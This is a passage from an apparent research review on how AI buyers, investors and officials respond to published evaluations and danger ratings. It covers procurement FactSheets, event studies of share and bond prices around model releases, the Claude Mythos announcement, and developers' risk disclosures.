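The study explains how people use scores better than it shows how common each practice is. The researchers found interviewees through professional networks, social media and recommendations, and at least 16 of the 19 were men. Many were building or studying AI models rather than buying them. People may also underestimate how much published scores influence them, since a model with a low score may never be among those they test.

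### Vendor disclosures in public procurement

Government agencies usually buy AI from a vendor, which has often built its product on another company's model. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, asks vendors to complete a FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions on topics such as intended use, training data and performance. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues analysed 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

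The vendors described their products' purpose much better than their performance. Of the 39 FactSheets, 16 got the top mark for describing the product's uses and limits, but 21 gave no performance results. Most of those 21 mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. Other FactSheets gave a number that readers couldn't interpret, such as 90% accuracy in internal testing. No vendor reported a result on a public dataset, so agencies couldn't compare products on the same test.

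Part of the reason is that FactSheets are also advertisements. The coalition publishes many of them in a searchable register, and vendors told the researchers that they hoped to attract customers. One reported that its product cut report-writing time by 70% to 90%. That figure may be useful to a buyer, but it doesn't measure mistakes in the reports.

Some vendors also feared that competitors would use public-records laws to obtain technical details. Others couldn't answer because they had built their products on models such as GPT-4 and didn't know what was in the training data. A developer's system card might provide some of this information, but it wouldn't cover data, instructions or safeguards the vendor had added.

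Agencies wanted different things from the document. One finance specialist didn't want technical details and asked only "how does it solve the problem?" Others wanted to know about training data because they worried about harm to women and people of colour. Many agencies lacked the expertise to judge a detailed answer and often relied on outside certificates for information security and general company practices. Those certificates don't cover whether a model is accurate or biased.

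An agency learns little about a vendor just from knowing that it has a FactSheet, because vendors must submit one to join the coalition or sell to its members. The coalition mainly reviews the answers for completeness, not accuracy.

The document was more useful for starting a conversation. Officials could treat a missing answer as a reason to ask another question, whereas the unravelling argument would have them assume the worst. For example, one vendor wrote that it dealt with bias through mandatory human review. An agency could then ask who did the reviewing and how often they overruled the system. One agency found that a vendor answered more openly once it trusted that the questions weren't a trap.

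Kuehnert and colleagues recommend that the coalition base its planned quality certification on more than FactSheets, and that agencies add audits, trials or tests of their own. The researchers worked closely with the coalition, which makes their unflattering findings more convincing. But they didn't follow individual purchases, so the study can't show how often a FactSheet changed what an agency bought.

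### What buyers might do with a safety rating

These studies give reasonable evidence that people can use a simple capability score to avoid bad systems, and that many professionals use scores to narrow their options. None measured what buyers do after seeing a threshold rating, such as OpenAI's High or Critical.

The closest evidence is indirect. One interviewee in Hardy and colleagues' study, who built safety tests for a company, found public benchmarks unsuitable because the company defined safety in its own way. In Awan and colleagues' survey, 15% of 170 complaints were about censorship, including refusals of harmless requests. Users of Grok, xAI's assistant, rated its content policy as their main reason for choosing it. These answers suggest that some users dislike safeguards, but not that they have read or reacted to a danger rating.

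Findings about how buyers respond to capability scores may not apply to danger ratings, because a bad choice harms different people. In Erlei and colleagues' experiment, participants who chose a low-quality option lost money themselves. If a model helps a stranger plan a cyber attack, most of the harm falls on people who never bought it. A company buying a model might therefore look closely at its accuracy and ignore its danger rating, unless the company feared legal liability or damage to its own systems.

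Researchers could test this directly by showing corporate buyers the same model at the same price and with the same scores, and telling only half of them that the developer had rated it High in cybersecurity. If 50% of buyers would normally choose the model, the study would need about 390 buyers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40%.

The average effect could be misleading, however, if buyers responded in opposite ways. Suppose the High rating raised the share who bought the model from 50% to 60% among security companies that wanted a powerful model, and lowered it from 50% to 40% among more cautious buyers. With equal numbers of each, the average would stay at 50% and the rating would seem to have no effect. The researchers would need to analyse the two groups separately and ask what each thought the rating meant.

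Researchers would also need to separate the effect of the rating from the effect of the restrictions that come with it. A High rating can mean identity checks and more refusals, which might put off buyers who don't care about the danger. They could show a third group of buyers the restrictions without the rating. Any difference between that group and buyers who saw both would then be due to the rating.

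## How investors and governments respond to published evaluations

Buyers seldom record why they chose a model. Share prices give a partial record of investors' reasons every trading day, because they reflect what investors expect a company to earn. Officials sometimes record their reasons in speeches, meetings and laws. When a model and its test results come out together, it is hard to tell which of the two investors or officials responded to, and sales figures have the same problem.

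### Measuring a surprise

Economists measure investors' reactions with an event study. They estimate how a share normally moves with the market, then subtract that from what the share did around an announcement:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is how strongly the share usually follows the market, and α is the share's usual return when the market is flat. If β is 1.2 and α is zero, a share that falls 6% when the market falls 2% has an abnormal return of −3.6%, because the market accounts for 2.4 percentage points of the fall. Researchers usually add up the abnormal returns for a few days around each event and average the totals over many events.

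The change in share price reflects only the part of the news that investors didn't expect. Suppose a developer's shares are worth 100 if its new model gets a High rating, which would restrict sales, and 120 if it doesn't. If investors think a High rating is 80% likely, the shares will trade at 104. A High rating then lowers the price by only 3.8%, although the shares are worth 20 less with it than without it. A lower rating would have raised the price by 15.4%. If investors had been certain of the High rating, the price wouldn't have moved at all, and a researcher might have wrongly concluded that they didn't care about it.

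According to *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), the method requires a listed company, an announcement with a public date, and a window short enough to contain no other important news. Even then, it measures how much investors expect an event to cost rather than its actual cost.

An event study also needs many events. If a share's abnormal return over the window has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the study needs about 70 announcements to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 1 percentage point. There have been far fewer surprising threshold ratings than that.

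### Leaks, mixed news and missing share prices

AI announcements often fail these requirements. A leak in late March 2026 revealed Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic withheld because of its skill at cyber attacks, before the system card was published on April 7. Some people knew even earlier, because large companies in Anthropic's early-access program were already using the model in March. Mosk (2026) found in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* that these companies nearly doubled the number of software flaws they disclosed that month. An event study dated April 7 would miss whatever investors had learned by then.

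Evaluation results can also arrive with other news, which makes their effect on share prices hard to isolate. In February 2026 Anthropic launched a tool that searches software for security flaws and reported that it had found more than 500 serious ones. Shares in the security companies Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler fell by over 10% that week. But Palo Alto had also reported disappointing profits, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWD, PANW, ZS, Other Cybersecurity Stocks Fall Hard On New AI Scare*. Leaving out Palo Alto would remove the effect of its profits but wouldn't separate the effect of the test result from that of the launch of a possible competitor.

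Until recently, the two developers whose ratings matter most had no public share price. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. OpenAI is still private and may list as early as 2027, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Researchers can instead study the share prices of listed companies that own part of a developer, such as Amazon, but an evaluation's effect on those prices is diluted. If a stake made up 5% of the owner's value, a 20% fall in the developer's value would lower the owner's share price by only 1%.

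### Shares around 65 model releases

The largest study of AI releases and share prices is Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski's *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026). They measured weekly growth in the use of AI models on OpenRouter, the marketplace for programmers, and estimated each company's exposure, meaning how closely its shares had moved with that growth. They then compared the most exposed fifth of companies with the least exposed fifth around the dates of 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI and 36 by other developers.

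For releases by the five leading developers, the most exposed shares beat the least exposed by 1.7% from the release day to five trading days later. Adjusting for other known influences on returns reduced the gap to 0.9%, which was significant only at the 10% level. The responses to the other 36 releases were weaker.

Part of the rise came before the releases. Investors may have anticipated them, or developers may tend to release models when the market is already favouring companies that benefit from AI. Borri and colleagues found that the most exposed shares also beat the least exposed in weeks without a major release, by 0.34% a week, compared with 0.60% a week over the whole period.

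The study can't separate the effect of evaluation results from the effect of the releases themselves, because its events are release dates, when investors learn about a model's scores, price, features and availability together. It also doesn't measure what investors think of a particular developer. The most exposed company in the S&P 500 index of large American companies was AppLovin, which makes advertising software.

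A model's score on one benchmark can often be predicted from its scores on others. Researchers could better estimate how scores affect share prices by testing whether shares moved more when a model scored ten points above the prediction than when it matched it. They would still have to account for the model's price and publicity, since a developer may promote an unusually good model more heavily.

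A smaller exercise in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) shows why a comparison group is needed. Around one AI-related event in February 2026, trading volume in eight companies that sell older kinds of financial technology rose to about twice its normal level. Volume in seven software and infrastructure companies chosen as controls rose by almost as much, so the increase wasn't specific to the companies that AI seemed to threaten.

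### Bond yields and open models

Government bond yields could indicate whether investors expect AI to change the whole economy. A 2025 study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell around major AI model releases. Most of those models were closed, meaning they run only through the developer or its partners. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify.

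The combined sample had 24 closed and 23 open models. Yields typically fell by about 0.1 percentage points for closed models and rose by about the same amount for open ones, from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after. Across all the models, the change was roughly zero. The opposite movements could mean that investors expect open and closed models to have different economic effects, or that something else was happening when developers released them.

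The windows overlap heavily, because 47 separate windows of 31 trading days would take nearly six years and the releases took place over about three. Björkegren used a regression to divide each day's change among the releases around it, which works if their effects add together.

Unlike the share study, this one compared the market's response with a measure of model quality. Yields did not respond meaningfully differently to models with high and low scores on LMArena, the public leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena. This is weak evidence that investors ignore scores, because Björkegren used ratings recorded in August 2025, up to nearly three years after the releases, rather than the scores investors saw at the time. The ratings also came from users' votes rather than developers' own results, and a model can score well without changing anyone's forecast for the American economy.

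### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Two Chinese models, DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, were released in January 2025 and July 2026 respectively. Each was close to the best models of its time on published benchmarks. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares how share prices moved after each release.

| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | January 20, 2025 | July 16, 2026 |
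| Period measured | January 24–27 | July 15–17 |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| NVIDIA, which makes AI chips | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer | no data | −35.1% |
| MiniMax, a Chinese developer | no data | −17.1% |

R1's scores were public on January 20, but market prices moved mainly from January 24, after data on its adoption and outside analyses had spread. If the scores had been enough to alarm investors, market prices should have fallen sooner. According to the market commentary Taboga cites, investors were reacting partly to DeepSeek's claim that it had trained the model very cheaply, which suggested that developers would need fewer chips. Kimi K3 cost much more to use than R1, and its price was closer to those of American models. In Kimi K3's case, the heaviest losses in the table fell on other Chinese developers, which sold similar models.

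Both models had strong scores, so scores alone can't explain which companies lost most. The difference fits news about costs and competition better. Most of DeepSeek's cost figures came from the company itself, and later analyses cast doubt on them. Investors may therefore have reacted strongly to a developer's unverified claim, though the claim was about cost rather than performance or danger.

Taboga warns against treating any of these figures as the effect of a release. They are raw price changes, not adjusted for market movements. Both periods overlapped with an earnings season, and the second also included a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. A comparison of only two releases can suggest explanations but can't test them.

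### Whether investors price AI risk

In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) examined whether investors "price" AI risks, meaning that shares sensitive to those risks earn higher or lower returns on average. Shen grouped the topics of 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risk from 2016 to 2025 into seven kinds of risk, then estimated how sensitive each company's shares were to unexpected changes in the coverage.

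Only the category labelled misinformation was reliably linked to share returns. Shares that rose most when this coverage increased earned about 0.5% a month more than those at the other extreme, after adjustment for standard risk factors. The label is misleading because coverage peaked mainly in response to news about regulation, such as the EU's AI Act and companies' voluntary safety commitments. Shen interprets the extra return as compensation for uncertainty about AI policy.

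Shen couldn't test AI system safety, the category closest to dangerous-capability evaluations, because it didn't produce a usable series, so the study doesn't show whether investors care about it. Even a clean null result wouldn't have shown that they don't, because investors can avoid a risk to one company by owning many others. A bad rating could cut a developer's share price by 20% without raising the average return on AI-sensitive shares. The study also measures newspaper coverage, which mixes evaluation results with lawsuits, accidents and opinion.

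### Security shares and Claude Mythos

No published event study appears to have examined a threshold rating or a system card. The nearest evidence is news reports on cybersecurity shares around the time of the Mythos announcement, especially the shares of CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which both had early access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. The reports are RTTNews' *Cybersecurity Stocks Fall After Anthropic AI Security Report* (2026), Webull's *Anthropic Locks Down Claude Mythos Over Hack Risk*, CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* and BNN Bloomberg's *CrowdStrike shares fall as ‘Mythos moment’ fails to cheer investors* (2026).

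| Date in 2026 | News | Share prices |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | Leak about Mythos | CrowdStrike −7%, Palo Alto −6%, a fund of security shares about −3% |
| April 7 | System card, Project Glasswing and its partners | CrowdStrike +6.2%, Palo Alto nearly +5% |
| April 9 | Reports cite Anthropic's claims about Mythos | Many security and software shares fall sharply |
| June 4 | CrowdStrike's financial forecasts | CrowdStrike −7% |

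The same model apparently made shares in security companies fall, rise and fall again. These companies might lose customers if AI finds flaws more cheaply, or gain them if attacks become more common, so investors could reasonably have changed their minds. But journalists choose an explanation after seeing which way prices moved, and they can cite a capable model as the reason for a move in either direction.

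Investors had known about the model's abilities for more than a week before the rise on April 7, and the clearest good news for CrowdStrike and Palo Alto was that Anthropic had chosen them as partners. The rise therefore isn't evidence that investors found the system card reassuring. A researcher could estimate the value of the partnership by comparing the two companies with similar ones that Anthropic hadn't named. The system card could explain at most the movement that both groups shared, and other news about the industry could have caused some of that. In June, CrowdStrike's own forecasts set off a fall as large as the one after the leak, even though Mythos had increased demand for security software.

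GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating would be even harder to study. OpenAI has no listed shares, and it had already announced that it "cannot rule out" critical capabilities, so some of the news was out before the rating. A new result for a model already on sale, such as an outside evaluator's report or a changed rating, would be easier to study. Now that Anthropic is listed, researchers can check whether its share price moves when such results are published.

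### What companies tell investors

A company that sells shares must warn investors about serious risks to its business. It has a strong reason to mention as many as possible, because investors will find it harder to sue over a loss if the company warned them of the cause.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) drew on 1,901 AI incidents and compared incidents with the filings of the companies involved. The filings covered half of the incidents the researchers could match, nearly always because the company had mentioned that type of risk earlier. They covered system failures much more often than harms to society, and the researchers suggest that companies add a missing risk only when someone can hold them accountable for it. An investor can therefore learn from a filing what might cost the company money, but should be slow to conclude that a harm is unlikely because the filing omits it.

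Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October 2026, devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warns that AI could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". It also tells investors that decisions to release a model are judgement calls, and that it can't guarantee it will identify every capability that needs restricting, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

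These statements carry less information about the reliability of Anthropic's ratings than they seem to, because a developer with excellent tests would have the same legal reason to admit that its tests might fail. Investors would learn much more from a statement that a particular test had missed a particular danger, because a developer with reliable tests couldn't truthfully say so.

Readers also disagreed about the filing's tone. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* highlighted its warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was playing the danger down and trying to sound as normal as possible. They differed because CBS News was comparing Anthropic with ordinary companies, while Mowshowitz was comparing the filing with Anthropic's earlier statements about AI.

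WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day of trading. The prospectus and its warnings had been public for weeks, so both the offer price and the closing price already reflected investors' views of them. The rise therefore doesn't show that investors dismissed the warnings.

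### What officials did after the Mythos announcement

The best-documented government response to a developer's claims about danger also concerns Mythos. Mosk cites an April 13 Reuters report that Jerome Powell, the chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned the heads of large banks about the model. Three days later, Reuters reported that the Bank of England was testing AI's risks to the financial system. The bank's governor said that Mythos might "crack the whole cyber risk world open".

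Officials responded within about ten days, but it isn't clear what persuaded them. They may have relied on the system card, on Anthropic's decision to withhold the model, or on private information. JPMorganChase was among the first organisations with access to Mythos, so at least one large bank could have had its own evidence.

Officials also didn't need much confidence in the claim to warn the banks. Suppose a meeting costs 1 and would prevent losses of 50 if the danger is real. It is worth holding if the danger is more than 2% likely. Delaying the model's release, if that cost 40 and prevented the same losses, would be worthwhile only if the danger were more than 80% likely. The meetings show that officials took the claim seriously enough to give a warning, but not that they believed it.

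Governments also ran their own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos in April, and CAISI, its American counterpart, ran several models on ExploitBench, which tests how well a model can build attacks on known flaws. Mosk reports that Mythos scored 57.2, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1. With these results, officials no longer had to rely on Anthropic's claim that Mythos was well ahead of publicly available models.

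Some rules are designed to rely on developers' assessments. Under California's SB 53, a large developer could break the law if its safety framework promises certain safeguards for a High rating and it gives that rating without applying them. The EU's AI Office receives assessments from companies that have signed the safety chapter of the code of practice. In both cases, officials can ask about a result without having run the test, but the developer still chooses most of what the test measures and may hesitate to give a rating that now brings legal duties.

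### Misreading and inaction

Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that evaluations could lose their influence on policy even if they are technically sound. Two of his worries concern how officials and the public respond to results. He wrote when OpenAI's o1 was a recent model.

Leicht calls the first the "rabbit-duck problem", after the drawing that can look like either animal. An evaluation typically finds that a model does something dangerous under certain conditions. People who already worried about the danger notice what the model did, while sceptics notice the conditions, such as testers telling it to misbehave. Both sides can cite the same result, so they struggle to agree on a threshold for restricting a model. Leicht suggests measuring how models tend to behave without such prompting and explaining how much harm a capability would add in practice.

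Leicht's second worry is that governments and the public will get used to alarming results that change nothing. If the results show serious danger now, it is a scandal that developers still release the models. If they show only where the technology is heading, which he thinks more likely, dramatic publicity will make later warnings less credible. Sceptics could point out that evaluators had raised concerns about o1 and that nothing terrible followed. He says somebody should turn each evaluation into a clear recommendation, from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations", and state whether it concerns the present model or future ones.

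The reaction to Mythos fits the first worry well. Sceptics discounted the danger because of the test conditions, while others wrote as if Mythos could break into any major system. Investors in security companies seem to have had a similar difficulty, since they could see the model as either a rival to those companies or a source of new customers. But officials could warn banks and order tests without settling the disagreement, which suggests that ambiguous results hinder burdensome restrictions more than easy precautions.

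The second worry fits less well. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public, which is close to the clear recommendation Leicht wanted, and central banks responded. OpenAI's High ratings in biology also led to safeguards under the company's own rules. But Anthropic began selling a more capable successor, with guardrails, in June. Readers who remember only that a model "too dangerous to release" was followed by a product two months later may take the next warning less seriously.

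When an evaluation warns of harm and none occurs, whether officials should trust the next warning less depends on what people did about the first one. Suppose an official thinks the first warning is 50% likely to be right. If it is right, the chance of visible harm is 60% when everybody ignores it and 10% when people take precautions. If it is wrong, there is no harm. If people ignore the warning and nothing happens, the official should lower the probability that it was right to 29%. If they take precautions and nothing happens, the official should lower it only to 47%.

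In Mosk's data, companies with early access to Mythos disclosed more than twice as many flaws as before, relative to Chinese companies without it, and the number of flaws that attackers exploited didn't rise. The lack of a rise is weak evidence of a false alarm, because the companies were using the model to repair their software while Anthropic kept it from the public, and we can infer little about what attackers would have done with it.
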